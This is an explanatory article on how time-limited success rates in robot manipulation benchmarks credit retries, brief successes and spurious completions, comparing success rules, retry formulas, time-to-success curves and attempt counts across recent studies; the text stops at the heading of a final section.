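# Repeated attempts and flailing counted as success in time-limited robot manipulation tests

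## What does a time-limited success test record, and what does it leave out?

In robot manipulation, robots move objects by grasping, pushing, lifting and placing them. Researchers usually test a manipulation system by running it many times on the same task and counting the runs in which the objects reach the requested arrangement within a time limit. The percentage of successful runs is the field's standard measure of ability. A run counts as a full success whether the robot succeeded at its first grasp or its fifth.

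Suppose the task is "put the cup on the plate" and the limit is 60 seconds. In one invented run, the gripper closes around the cup, lifts it, and sets it on the plate after 9 seconds. In another, the gripper closes too near the rim and the cup slips out. The arm repeats the same grasp twice, dropping the cup both times and knocking a spoon off the table on the second repeat. It then shoves the cup sideways until it stops against the plate, grips it there, and gets it onto the plate after 54 seconds. The test records a 1 for both runs because the cup was on the plate within the limit.

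Roboticists call the learned controller in such a test a policy. It maps camera images, the robot's own state (joint angles, gripper width) and an instruction to movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are pretrained on images and text, then trained further to output robot actions. Each test run, called an episode, starts from a reset scene and lasts until success, failure or the time limit. The limit can be set in seconds or in control steps, each of which is one command to the arm. A rule called the success check decides whether the scene is in the goal state. Code applies this rule in simulation, though a person often applies it when the test uses a real robot.

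*From Reasoning to Action* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models on the ten simulated tasks of the LIBERO-10 benchmark. An episode ended when the success check passed, the model declared itself done or gave up, the model used up its 80 calls or its spending cap, or the arm reached 900 control steps. Only episodes that passed the success check counted as successes, regardless of whether the model declared itself done.

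Each episode *i* thus gets an outcome sᵢ of 1 or 0, and over N episodes

success rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N.

Success rates are often based on few episodes. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) typically used 20 episodes per evaluation in simulation and 10 on a real arm, so one lucky lift on the real arm adds ten percentage points to the success rate.

### Three rules for when success counts

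The goal state can come and go within an episode, so a test also needs a rule about when it counts. Write g(t) = 1 if the scene is in the goal state at control step t, and 0 otherwise, and let T be the last step. Three rules are in use:

- Any moment: s = 1 if g(t) = 1 at one or more steps.
- Last step: s = 1 if g(T) = 1.
- Set period: s = 1 if g(t) = 1 at every step of a stated window, for example the final second.

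In a 20-second test of "lift the can", the arm might raise the can at 6 seconds, drop it at 6.4 seconds, and never get hold of it again. The any-moment rule scores this run 1, while the last-step rule and a rule that requires the can to stay up for the whole final second both score it 0. The table compares this run with some other possible runs.

| What happens in the 20 seconds | Any moment | Last step | Whole final second |
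| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifts at 6 s, drops at 6.4 s, never regrasps | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First lifts at 19.7 s, still holding at the end | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drops the can three times, lifts at 15 s, holds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lifts at 4 s, holds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the same full-length episodes, an any-moment score is always at least as high as a last-step score, which is always at least as high as a final-second score. The rules differ in how long success must last, but none of them separates the bottom two rows.

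Schroeder and colleagues used the any-moment rule to evaluate policies trained with SOLE-R1, a model that watches video of a robot and estimates its progress. Those estimates were the only reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Each evaluation episode ran for a fixed number of steps and counted as a success if the success condition held at any of them. Schroeder and colleagues state that brief successes count, such as a momentary lift, and that earlier work of this kind did the same. On the real arm, a "pick can" episode passes if the robot visibly lifts the can off the table at any point. In another task, the gripper must touch a strawberry among other objects. The rule suits that task because a touch doesn't need to last. It less clearly suits lifting, since someone who asks a robot to pick up a can presumably wants it to stay up.

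The any-moment rule also appears elsewhere. *OpenRUA* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate robots, applies the benchmark's success check at every simulation step and keeps a success even if the state later changes. *Logs and Results*, a documentation page for the robot-training software RLinf, lists a measure called success_once, which records at least one success per episode, and describes it simply as the task success rate.

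*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) tests a method that switches a simulated robot between quick reactions and slower planning. It counts an episode as a success only if the final step is successful, so picking up an object and then dropping it doesn't count. Fifty of the tasks come from Metaworld, a manipulation benchmark whose *Evaluation* page counts success at any point in the episode. Metaworld's sample code moves on as soon as the robot succeeds and allows 500 steps by default, while Goh and colleagues allowed 200. A longer limit can raise a score by itself. Goh and colleagues measured 84% on these tasks for TD-MPC2, the planner they wanted to speed up. Metaworld's success rule would give at least 84% on the same runs, and the size of any increase would depend on how often the robot succeeded but no longer met the goal at the final step. Policies on the MolmoSpaces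 benchmark sometimes lose a success in this way.

If an episode stops at the first success, its last step is successful by construction, so the last-step rule gives the same result as the any-moment rule. The two rules can differ only if the robot keeps going after it succeeds. The *Setup* page for ManiSkill, another simulation benchmark, accordingly tells users to turn off early endings during evaluation, and the software records both success_once (any point) and success_at_end (final step) for each episode. The gap between the two rates is the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal and then lost it, so it seems worth reporting both.

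Rules that require the robot to hold a successful position for a set period are stricter. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a lifting episode lasts 5 seconds, and the object must stay more than 4 cm up and within 5 cm of its goal position throughout the final second. A reaching episode presents three targets for 4 seconds each, and the arm must stay within 10 cm of each target for the last of those seconds. This rule gives no credit for brushing past a target, but it still gives full credit to an arm that flails for the first three seconds and then holds still within range.

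### Success with both arms still

All of these rules depend only on the state of the scene, not on how it got that way. As a result, one benchmark counted successes that the robot had no part in.

In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026) set out to show that a sizeable simulated evaluation can be cheap, at about $3.50 of rented computing for 200 episodes. They used a task from a public benchmark in which a robot arm must pick up a box and place it inside a circle on the table within 15 seconds. Five of the 200 starting scenes registered success at about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had meaningfully acted. In these scenes the box starts directly above the circle, and in the one they illustrate, the check passes while both of the robot's arms are stationary. The same five scenes, and no others, registered this early success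 in every evaluation whose results they kept, whichever policy was running, which suggests that the benchmark's starting positions are the cause.

A policy that does nothing would therefore score 5 out of 200, or 2.5%. This error is small for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, but it mattered a good deal here because the policies were weak and had learned from only about a hundred demonstrations. Three independently trained versions of one policy scored 7.5%, 14% and 5% with the five scenes included, and 5.1%, 11.8% and 2.6% over the remaining 195. Five of the third version's ten recorded successes were therefore spurious. Six other evaluations fell from 2.5% to zero when the five scenes were excluded.

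The 0-or-1 outcomes alone would have hidden all this, because the check returned the same 1 when gravity put the box in the circle as it returns for a careful placement. It shows up because the software also stored the time of each success. Kshirsagar and Rypkema discarded every completion under one second and watched the recording of each claimed success instead of relying on the software's flag. Letting the scene settle before the clock starts, as *From Reasoning to Action* does with ten neutral steps, probably would not have helped, because the box would have settled into the circle and passed the check at once.

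### What a 1 leaves out

The record omits the number of attempts as well as the cause of the result. An attempt is one continuous try at a step such as a grasp. The clean cup run contained one grasp attempt and the messy run contained four. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot control, that a 90% success rate with retries is not equivalent to 90% success on the first attempt. They ask evaluators to state the time limit and how they treat retries, aborted runs and human assistance. Assistance needs reporting because a score of 1 also doesn't show whether a person steadied the plate.

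The messy run is invented, but similar ones happen. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes a simulated episode in which π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, picks up a black bowl, drops it, picks it up again and puts it on a plate, as the task requires. In a success rate, that episode counts the same as one in which the bowl never slipped.

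The result also leaves out how long the robot took, which was 9 seconds in one case and 54 in the other in the cup example. Recording the time takes almost no effort, and *OpenRUA* stores the first successful step of every episode. Force is left out too, so a robot that crushes the can while lifting it would pass "pick can". Force is harder to record than time because it requires a sensor and someone to read it. The real arms in the SOLE-R1 study had force-torque sensors, but the experiments did not use them.

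A success result can leave out what happened to other objects, such as a spoon knocked to the floor. *ManipScope* (2026), a test of whether policies follow instructions, logs how far the requested object and the distractors moved in each object-picking episode. It sorts failures by whether the requested object, a distractor, both or neither moved more than 5 cm. It doesn't sort successes this way, even though it logs the same distances for them.

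A policy's overall success rate leaves out the same things as the result of a single episode. *RoboEval* (2025) points out that two policies can share a success rate even when one is fluent and robust and the other is brittle and erratic. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) uses a model to estimate task progress from video, then scores successful runs by how directly they advanced and how much they stalled or slid back. Of 16 policies on a simulated benchmark, the one with the highest success rate (11.5%) ranked eighth for the quality of its successes. The one with the best quality score succeeded only 2.8% of the time, so that score rests on very few runs, and the progress estimates can be wrong. Even so, policies can rank differently on success rate and on quality, and a table of success rates doesn't show the quality ranking.

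### Why this matters to the person who asked

Someone who asks for a cup to be put on a plate usually also wants the cup unbroken, a nearby spoon left where it was, and the job done without a minute of banging. They don't say so because another person would take it for granted. A success check covers only what its author wrote down, so a policy can pass it while doing the task in a way the person would reject.

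Test designers do include requirements about how the robot performs a task when the task makes them obvious. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) has a task in which the robot must lift, return and release jelly without causing damage at any point. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) requires the robot to lift a book without disturbing the book holder, and to pick up a bowl of beads without spilling any. In *FM-VLA* (2026), a robot must find a block hidden under one of two cups, and it fails if it lifts either cup more than once, because the policy is supposed to remember where it has already looked. Most success checks don't count repeats, although this example shows that they can.

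Other evaluations separately measure how the robot performs the task. *Shades of Success* (2026) reviews several that measure completion time, smoothness, collisions and slips as well as the success rate. It also reviews Eval-Actions, which combines motion measures with experts' grades and preference rankings. Such grades and rankings come closer to what people want from a robot, but human feedback is slow to collect.

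The bare success check is easier to run than these alternatives, other laboratories can reproduce it, and it leaves the robot free to find its own way of doing the task. It also credits recovery, which people often want because a robot that drops a bowl and picks it up again is more useful than one that drops the bowl and stops. But it gives the same score to a quick, sensible second try as to a success that took most of a minute of shoving a cup around, so the success rate can't be used to tell which of these a policy does.

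## How much can repeated attempts raise a success rate?

Suppose every attempt takes 10 seconds and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it. A robot with time for k attempts fails the episode only if all k attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. This gives

success rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p = 0.4, the success rate is 40% with a 10-second limit, which leaves room for one attempt. It rises to 1 − 0.6² = 64% with a 20-second limit and 1 − 0.6⁶ = 95.3% with a 60-second limit. The policy is no better at grasping in the longer tests, since its first-attempt success rate (the share of all episodes that succeed without a retry) stays at 40%. At 60 seconds, the other 55.3 points come from recovered successes, which are episodes that succeed after at least one failed attempt. These make up 58% of all successes.

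A policy with p = 0.9 that never retries, perhaps because it freezes after a miss, scores 90% at any limit of 10 seconds or more. The 40% policy overtakes it at 50 seconds, when five attempts give 92.2%. If the 90% policy also retries, it reaches 99% at 20 seconds and fails about one episode in a million at 60 seconds. The gap between the two retrying policies is 50 points at 10 seconds, 35 points at 20 seconds and less than 5 points at 60 seconds. A typical evaluation could easily miss a gap that small, since the 40% policy has a 38% chance of a perfect score over 20 episodes with a 60-second limit.

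### Why real retries help less than the formula suggests

A failed attempt is often a sign that the scene is hard for this policy, which the formula doesn't account for. Suppose that in half the scenes the cup stands in the open and p = 0.8, while in the other half it stands against a wall where the policy's usual grasp can't fit, so p = 0. The average p is still 0.4, so a 10-second test gives a 40% success rate. A second attempt raises this only to 48%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%.

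After one failure, the cup is against the wall in five out of six remaining episodes. The next attempt's chance of success has dropped from 40% to about 13%, and it keeps dropping with further failures. Any variation between scenes has this effect to some degree, because the easy scenes tend to succeed early and the hard ones remain. Since (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p, its average over scenes is at least as large as its value at the average p. Putting the average p into the formula therefore gives an upper bound on the success rate.

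The bound holds only if the chance of success within a scene doesn't rise from one attempt to the next. It could rise if a failed grasp knocked the cup away from the wall, or if the policy corrected its aim.

Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) tested this almost directly in *FAR*. They gave simulated robots up to five attempts at each task. After a failure they left the objects where they were, returned the arm to its start pose and ran the same policy again, so an "attempt" here is a whole run at the task, not a single grasp. Across six tasks, success rose from 47.0% with one attempt to 59.1% with up to five. Applying the formula to each task and averaging the results gives about 95%. On a further set of simulated tasks, success rose from 52.2% to 64.9%, whereas the formula gives about 92%. If all four retries were equally likely to succeed, the gain on the six tasks would imply roughly a 6%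 chance of success per retry, compared with 47% for the first attempt.

The gain varied a lot by task. Retries raised the success rate for door opening from 46.7% to 80.7%, though results differed widely between repeats of the experiment. For a cube-poking task, the rate rose only from 36.0% to 37.3%. Hao and colleagues observe that plain retries often repeat similar behaviour, and that failures leave the robot in situations its training demonstrations rarely covered. Their method adjusts the policy after each failure to avoid the actions that seem to have caused it, and adds small random movements. This raised the two averages to 63.4% and 70.9%, still far below what independent attempts would give.

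Success rates rise much more when each attempt is a separate run from a fresh start. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures how often at least one of k separate runs succeeds (pass@k). The average over its tasks rises from 33% for one run to 92% for 32 runs. On a cube-stacking task it rises from 2% to 50%, close to the 48% that the retry formula gives for p = 0.02 and k = 32. These results show that the policy sometimes produces the right movements, but not how often it would succeed in a single episode 32 times as long, because a robot that retries within an episode has to start with the objects wherever its last failed attempt left them.

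### When a failure can't be undone

A cup that rolls off the table is usually out of the robot's reach for good. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, loses the object permanently with probability d, and otherwise leaves the robot free to try again. To succeed on attempt j, the robot must first get through j − 1 attempts that neither succeed nor lose the object. Adding up these chances for the first k attempts gives

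success rate = p/(p + d) × [1 − (1 − p − d)ᵏ].

As k grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the success rate approaches p/(p + d). With p = 0.4 and d = 0.1, the limit is 80%. The robot reaches 60% after two attempts and 78.8% after six, so more time can add just over one percentage point.

A gentler policy can reach a higher success rate over many attempts even if each attempt is less likely to succeed. With p = 0.3 and d = 0.01, the ceiling is 96.8%. This policy is slightly behind the rougher one after four attempts (74.8% against 75.0%) and ahead after five (81.6% against 77.5%).

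Starting a retry can also spoil an episode that was about to succeed. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, added a small failure detector to existing VLAs. When it predicts failure, the arm retraces its recent motion backwards and the unchanged policy tries again. If this rescues a fraction c of the failures and disrupts a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

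c × (old failure rate) − b × (old success rate).

On an easy group of tasks, one VLA, π0.5, succeeded 124 times for every failure, so disrupting 1% of the successes would lose more than rescuing every failure would gain. On a harder group, LIBERO-Long, the method raised the success rates of three VLAs by 1.6 to 7.4 percentage points. On one of the easier groups, it lowered the success rate of SmolVLA, the smallest of the three, by 0.2 points.

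### A success rate is one point on a curve

All of these success rates depend on the time limit. An evaluator can remove much of that dependence by recording when each run succeeded. Let T be the time at which a run first succeeds. The time-to-success distribution is

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

or the share of runs that have succeeded by time t. A success rate with limit τ is just F(τ), the height of the curve at one time. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, proposes making the whole curve the basic result of a real-robot evaluation and deriving other measures from it.

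One such measure is the median time to success, the earliest t at which F(t) reaches 50%. It doesn't exist if fewer than half the runs ever succeed. Another is the restricted mean time, which is the area above the curve up to the limit:

restricted mean time = ∫₀^τ (1 − F(t)) dt.

This equals the average time per run if every run without a success counts as τ seconds. The table gives these measures for the invented policies above, assuming each attempt takes 10 seconds and the restricted mean has a 60-second limit.

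| Policy | F(10 s) | F(20 s) | F(60 s) | Median | Restricted mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.9, retries | 90% | 99% | 99.9999% | 10 s | 11.1 s |
| p = 0.9, never retries | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10 s | 15.0 s |
| p = 0.4, retries | 40% | 64% | 95.3% | 20 s | 23.8 s |
| p = 0.4, loses the object with d = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 78.8% | 20 s | 27.8 s |
| p = 0.8 in half the scenes, 0 in the rest | 40% | 48% | 50.0% | none | 36.2 s |

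The success rates of the two policies that retry without losing anything are less than 5 percentage points apart at 60 seconds, but the weaker policy takes more than twice as long on average. The 90% policy that never retries has a shorter restricted mean time than the 40% policy that does, but a lower success rate at 60 seconds. Their curves cross between 40 and 50 seconds, so the time limit determines which scores higher. Arkhangelskiy's real-robot curves also cross.

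F(t) never falls as t grows because it uses the any-moment rule. Under a last-step rule, a longer time limit can lower the success rate because the robot has more time to undo a success.

If a robot is still working when time runs out, the evaluator knows only that T is greater than the limit. Statisticians call such an observation censored. If the object is on the floor, the evaluator also knows that the robot would not have succeeded however long it had. Arkhangelskiy sets T = ∞ for these unrecoverable failures, which include items lost outside the workspace, items dropped and still not picked up when the episode ends, and safety stops.

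Suppose that of ten runs with a 60-second limit, six succeed, three time out and one knocks the object to the floor after 12 seconds. F(60) is 60%. With a 120-second limit, the success rate could be between 60% and 90%, depending on how many of the three timed-out runs would have succeeded. It could not be 100%, because the run that knocked the object to the floor has already failed. Standard methods for censored data assume that a run which stopped early would have done about as well as the others. If the evaluator treated the run with the fallen object as censored at 12 seconds, and all six successes came later, the estimate at 60 seconds would rise to six out of nine, or 66.7%.

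Timeouts are common enough for this to matter. In Arkhangelskiy's trials, a robot moved several items per episode from one bin to another, and each policy ran out of time in 64% to 89% of its episodes.

### How evaluators choose the limit

Many tests base their time limits on demonstrations, the recorded example runs used for training. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate limit for each task and difficulty level. For policies that turn camera images directly into movements, the limit is 1.2 times the 90th percentile of demonstration length. The resulting limits range from 6.27 to 420.5 seconds.

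Suppose the 90th-percentile demonstration takes 50 seconds, which makes the limit 60 seconds under such a rule. A policy that normally needs 40 seconds has enough time left to retry a 10-second grasp twice, while one that normally needs 60 seconds has no time to retry at all. The same limit therefore allows faster policies more retries.

Huang and colleagues also test general-purpose AI models that control the robot by issuing commands such as "move the gripper here". These models get four times as much simulated time and at most 150 decisions, and they have a separate leaderboard. The simulation pauses while any system computes its next move, so slow computation doesn't reduce the number of attempts it can make. It would do so on a real robot or under a real-time limit.

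Step limits differ even on a single benchmark, LIBERO-Long (also called LIBERO-10), so its reported success rates can come from tests that allowed quite different amounts of retrying. The original benchmark used a single limit of 600 steps for its own evaluations during training, while *From Reasoning to Action* allowed 900 control steps on the same ten tasks. Landeg and Tambe report that LeRobot, a widely used software library, sets its default limit just above the length of the longest training demonstration, with as few as 15 steps of slack. At 20 steps per second, that is less than a second, too short for a robot to do much about a dropped object. Landeg and Tambe doubled LeRobot's default to 1,040 steps, partly because the backward motions in their method use up steps.

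Some evaluators deliberately allow time for retries. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) uses a horizon of 300 for π0 and related models, noting that they benefit from time to retry, and 50 for another policy in the same comparison. Arkhangelskiy allows 30 seconds per item, about ten times what a person operating the same robot needs. *π∗0.6* (2025), which describes a VLA that improves through practice, reports about 90% success at both folding and labelling a box within 600 seconds. It also reports throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. This was useful on an easier laundry task, where throughput kept rising with further training after the success rate had neared its maximum.

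Evaluators also have some freedom to choose a time limit that makes the success rate look better. *FailPoint-X* (2026) scores ordinary runs at both 1.1 times the mean demonstration length, a limit fixed in advance, and 1,200 steps, a limit adopted after some results were known. The paper discloses when each limit was chosen and reports both scores, so readers can check whether a conclusion depends on the longer limit.

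### When extra time stops helping

Experiments with different time limits mostly find that longer limits raise success rates much less than the simple retry formula predicts, and sometimes not at all. Under that formula, success rates would keep rising with longer limits until they approached 100%.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MotorMind*, tested a system in which a general-purpose vision-language model controls a simulated arm through short movement commands. They varied the real time allowed per episode, including time the model spent thinking:

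| Time allowed | Success rate | Mean episode length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 s | 66.7% | 159.8 s |
| 450 s | 66.7% | 210.0 s |
| 900 s | 50.0% | 320.0 s |
| 3,600 s | 60.0% | 296.4 s |

The success rates for the three task groups behind each average are all multiples of ten, which suggests ten episodes per group and thirty per time limit. If so, 66.7% and 50.0% are 20 and 15 successes out of 30. Chance could easily produce that difference, so it doesn't show that extra time hurts. But the averages also don't show the steep rise that independent retries would bring when the time allowed grows twelvefold.

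The episode lengths suggest one reason. The average episode lasted under five minutes of the hour available, so most must have ended before time ran out. Li and colleagues identify premature claims of completion as a major source of failure in their system, and a robot that wrongly reports that it has finished won't retry. They also tested CaP-X, a system that writes a program for the robot, looks at the result and revises the program. Its success rate on the same task groups was 3.3% with one pass, 13.3% with up to five rounds and still 13.3% with up to ten.

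Policies that never signal completion can also gain little from extra time. When Landeg and Tambe doubled the step limit on LIBERO-Long, the success rates of their three VLAs rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 points. SmolVLA reached 61%, but it would have reached about 82% if the added steps had amounted to a second, independent try at the whole task. Having the arm back up before retrying, within the same doubled limit, added another 7.4 points for SmolVLA, at least twice the gain from extra time alone.

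The instructions in *LADDER* (2026) require one to ten pick-and-place steps, called subgoals, and the time limit grows with their number. In two of its three groups of tasks, each subgoal adds 20 seconds. A reference system that reads the simulator's true state, and so detects immediately when a subgoal is done, completes one in a median of 5.4 seconds. The limit therefore leaves time for several tries at each subgoal.

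One of the tested systems splits the instruction into subgoals, has a VLA carry them out, and checks a camera image whenever the gripper lets go of something. If the subgoal looks incomplete, the VLA tries again. This system completed 42.1% of all subgoals in the first half of the time allowed and only another 7.4% in the second half. *LADDER* concludes that a longer limit would help little. Across the benchmark, half of the failed episodes completed no subgoal after the first 28% of the time allowed. Successful episodes of the systems that rely on a VLA ended, on average, after 36% to 45% of the time allowed. Inspection of the runs showed that VLAs spent most of the time moving aimlessly and trying to reach the object.

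The strongest system on the benchmark behaved differently. It uses GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to choose each movement after looking at a new image. In two of the three groups of tasks, it went from about 60% of subgoals at half time to about 83% at the end, so a shorter limit would have cost it a lot. (In the remaining group it had almost levelled off by half time, at 78%.)

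A real-robot result from *LADDER* shows how much a success rate can depend on the step limit. A different system that also plans with a general-purpose model had 1,700 steps to place five objects, and it succeeded in 3 of 12 episodes. In all three, it placed the fourth object only after step 1,200, so its success rate would have been zero under the 950-step limit given to the other two systems tested on that task.

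## How are attempts counted, and how many do successful episodes contain?

Counting the successes that followed a failed attempt requires a rule for when an attempt starts and ends. The few studies that have counted them use different rules, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. For policies that retry at all, though, they mostly find that between a tenth and two fifths of successes came after at least one failed attempt.

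### Counting grasps and releases

One simple approach is to count how often the robot grasps and lets go. *MolmoSpaces* includes a simulated picking task in which the robot must lift a named object by at least 1 cm. For each successful episode, its developers counted "grasp-ungrasp transitions" before the success check passed. They did this for π0 and two related VLAs:

| Policy | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
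| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 4.63 | 5.26 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 2.65 | 2.74 | 1 |
| π0-FAST | 2.02 | 2.62 | 1 |

The phrase is unclear about whether a clean pick scores 0 or 1, which changes what the medians mean. If the rule counts releases, a robot that grasps once and lifts scores 0, so the median of 1 for π0.5 and π0-FAST means that at least half of their successes contained a failed grasp. If the rule counts grasps, a clean pick scores 1, and at least half of their successes were clean. On either reading, at least half of π0's successes included two or more failed grasps.

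The means are well above the medians because a minority of episodes contain many transitions. Ten invented episodes with 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9 transitions have a mean of 2.6, a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.8, which is close to the figures for π0.5. The last four episodes contain 22 of the 26 transitions. A typical successful episode therefore has fewer transitions than π0.5's mean of 2.65, and the messy ones have many more.

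Simple repetition can produce the same pattern even if no scenes are unusually hard. If each grasp had an 18% chance of holding, a robot would average about 4.6 failures before its first success, with a median of 3 and a standard deviation of 5.0, which nearly matches π0's figures. A mixture of easy and hard scenes could match them too, so these three statistics aren't enough to decide between the explanations. The share of successes with zero, one, two or more releases would be more informative.

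*MolmoSpaces* also compares stopping each episode at the first success with running it to the time limit, and finds that the π policies sometimes undo a success. The stopping rule affects attempt counts too. If the robot lifts a can by 1 cm and immediately drops it, stopping at the first success ends the count at the lift and leaves any later fumbling unrecorded. A stricter success check would count that drop as another failed attempt. Two benchmarks can therefore produce different counts for the same behaviour even if they define an attempt in the same way.

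### First-attempt success and recovered success

Xu, Sun and Zou (2026), in *Dr. Grasp-RL*, counted attempts by finger contact. They trained a simulated robot hand, mounted on an arm, to lift an object by 18 cm and keep it there for more than 2 seconds within a 20-second episode. An attempt begins when a finger touches the object and ends once no finger has touched it for 0.3 seconds. Contact with the palm or arm doesn't count. After a failed grasp, the policy continues from wherever the object has ended up.

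The policy has two versions. The "teacher" uses information that only a simulator can supply in full, such as the object's exact mass and friction. The "student" learned to imitate the teacher using information also available on a real robot. Xu and colleagues tested both on 5,031 objects that neither had trained on, with ten starting states per object, or about 50,000 episodes per version.

The student succeeded in 88.06% of these episodes. Of its successes, 80.6% came on the first attempt, 10.6% on the second, 4.3% on the third and 4.5% on the fourth or later. These are shares of successes, so they need to be multiplied by the success rate:

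first-attempt success rate = 0.8806 × 0.806 = 71.0%

recovered successes = 0.8806 × 0.194 = 17.1% of all episodes.

The student seems to cope less well with new objects when first-attempt success is counted separately from overall success. With the objects it trained on, it succeeded in 95.7% of episodes overall and 86.1% on the first attempt. With new objects, its overall success rate was 7.7 percentage points lower, but its first-attempt rate was about 15 points lower. Retries made up for roughly half of the drop in first-attempt success.

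Later attempts also succeeded less often. The first attempt succeeded in 71% of episodes, the second in about 32% of the remaining 29%, and the third in about 19% of those still left. The true success rates for the second and third attempts are somewhat higher, because some episodes ended without them. Still, the drop after the first attempt fits other retry experiments, in which a first failure makes a second one more likely.

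Xu and colleagues give the same breakdown for three earlier systems. With an arm attached, at most 0.8% of each system's successes came after the first attempt. RobustDexGrasp, the best of the three on new objects, succeeded in 61.8% of episodes overall and in 61.3% on the first attempt. The student leads it by 26 points overall but by only about 10 on first attempts, so most of the lead comes from retrying.

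The comparison is uneven because the earlier systems kept their own starting conditions and rules for ending an episode. If a system's episodes end when it drops the object, they can't include a recovery, even if the system is capable of one. The test, as well as the policies, may therefore explain why these systems almost never succeeded on later attempts. When the experimenters removed the arm and let the hand move freely, the same three systems made between 1.6% and 6.8% of their successes on later attempts, so they can recover at least occasionally.

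*HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports two success rates for many policies tested on a real robot. The first counts trials completed in one continuous attempt, and the second counts trials completed within three attempts. In each trial, a humanoid robot had to move an object, such as a red plug, out of a deep bin and into one of two neighbouring bins. The policies were versions of π0 and ACT, a smaller policy that learns from demonstrations without large-scale pretraining on robot data. Each version faced the same 20 starting arrangements.

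| Training data | ACT, first attempt | ACT, within three | π0, first attempt | π0, within three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic simulation | 5% | 5% | 45% | 55% |
| Simulation in which objects suddenly move | 10% | 15% | 60% | 70% |
| The same, with realistic images | 20% | 25% | 60% | 75% |
| 35 real demonstrations | 45% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Real demonstrations plus moving-object simulation | 65% | 75% | 65% | 85% |
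| The same, with realistic images | 65% | 80% | 75% | 95% |

Each trial is worth 5 percentage points, so each gain amounts to one to four trials. Across all twelve versions, the robot succeeded in 142 of 240 trials, and 25 of those successes (18%) needed more than one attempt. The share was similar for ACT (10 of 52) and π0 (15 of 90).

Whether a test counts success on the first attempt or within three attempts can change which training data look better. π0 trained on real demonstrations alone had 14 first-attempt successes, compared with 13 for π0 trained with added moving-object simulation. Within three attempts, the version with added simulation had 17 successes and the other had 14. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance, but if a paper reported only one of these counts, its ranking would depend on which one.

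Dong and colleagues define the second rate as success within three attempts, but they later attribute the gains to "up to three retries", which would allow four attempts. Their definition also doesn't specify what signals the start or end of an attempt, so another laboratory might count the same trials differently.

### Lower and higher counts elsewhere

Successes on a small, familiar task can be fairly clean. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, ran 1,340 episodes on a low-cost SO-101 arm, which had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket. The recordings show each time the gripper closed, and software checked the wrist camera's view to see whether the ball was between the jaws. Across the training recipes that worked, the first close was on the ball in:

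- 121 of π0.5's 130 successes (93%)
- 50 of SmolVLA's 56 (89%)
- 127 of ACT's 150 (85%)
- 41 of the 49 achieved by Diffusion Policy, another policy that learns from demonstrations (84%)

In total, 46 of 385 successes (12%) came after the gripper missed the ball the first time it closed. The share of successes that took more than one attempt could be higher, because this count leaves out robots that gripped the ball the first time, dropped it and had to try again.

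These successes appear to contain far fewer repeated attempts than those in *MolmoSpaces*, even though both studies tested π0.5. Cowling's policies had trained on demonstrations of the exact task, while *MolmoSpaces* tested policies in unfamiliar scenes without task-specific training. Cowling's time limit also left less time for retries. A typical success took 16.5 to 22 seconds, depending on the policy, so a robot that missed several times would often have run out of time.

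The pooled figures can hide large differences between models. Cowling tested two versions of Diffusion Policy, each trained on 100 demonstrations, that differed only in the randomness of their training. Both were poor at first grasps. One closed on the ball first time in 2 of 10 episodes, and the other in 1 of 20. But the first version succeeded in 6 of its 10 episodes, and the second in none of its 20. At least four of those six successes came after a missed first grasp, so the success rate here mostly measured whether the policy could find the ball after missing it.

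Retries seem to matter more on longer or more delicate tasks. In *RoboARCade*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) let general-purpose AI models directly control simulated robots on 22 tasks, most with several subtasks such as closing a lid or turning a knob. With the better of two control interfaces, GPT-6 Astra completed 34% of subtasks on the first try, 43% within two tries and 50% after five or more. So about a third of the subtasks it completed took more than one try.

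*CoTacWAM* (2026) describes a robot policy that combines vision and touch. Retries raised its success rate from 50% to 80% on a real insertion task and from 80% to 100% on wiping. The table compares the share of recovered successes across the studies, calculated from their published rates.

| Study | What counts as one attempt | Successes after the first attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cowling, four policies | One closing of the gripper | At least 12% |
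| Dong and colleagues, ACT and π0 | A continuous try at moving the object | 18% |
| Xu and colleagues, student on new objects | Finger contact, until 0.3 s without any | 19% |
| Hao and colleagues, six simulated tasks | A whole run at the task | 20% |
| Sharma and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | A try at one subtask | 32% |
| *CoTacWAM*, insertion | The initial attempt, before any correction | 38% |

Several of these shares are close to one fifth, but I wouldn't conclude much from that because the tasks, limits and rules differ so widely.

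 The sample is also skewed, since researchers who count retries tend to be studying policies that make them.

Counting attempts only in successful episodes also misses the attempts in failed ones. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) compares a policy before and after reinforcement learning on 183 starting states from which both versions failed. The trained version made 3.2 pick-and-place attempts per episode, compared with 2.4 before training. An evaluator has to include attempts from failed episodes to estimate the chance of success per attempt.

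### A procedure for counting attempts

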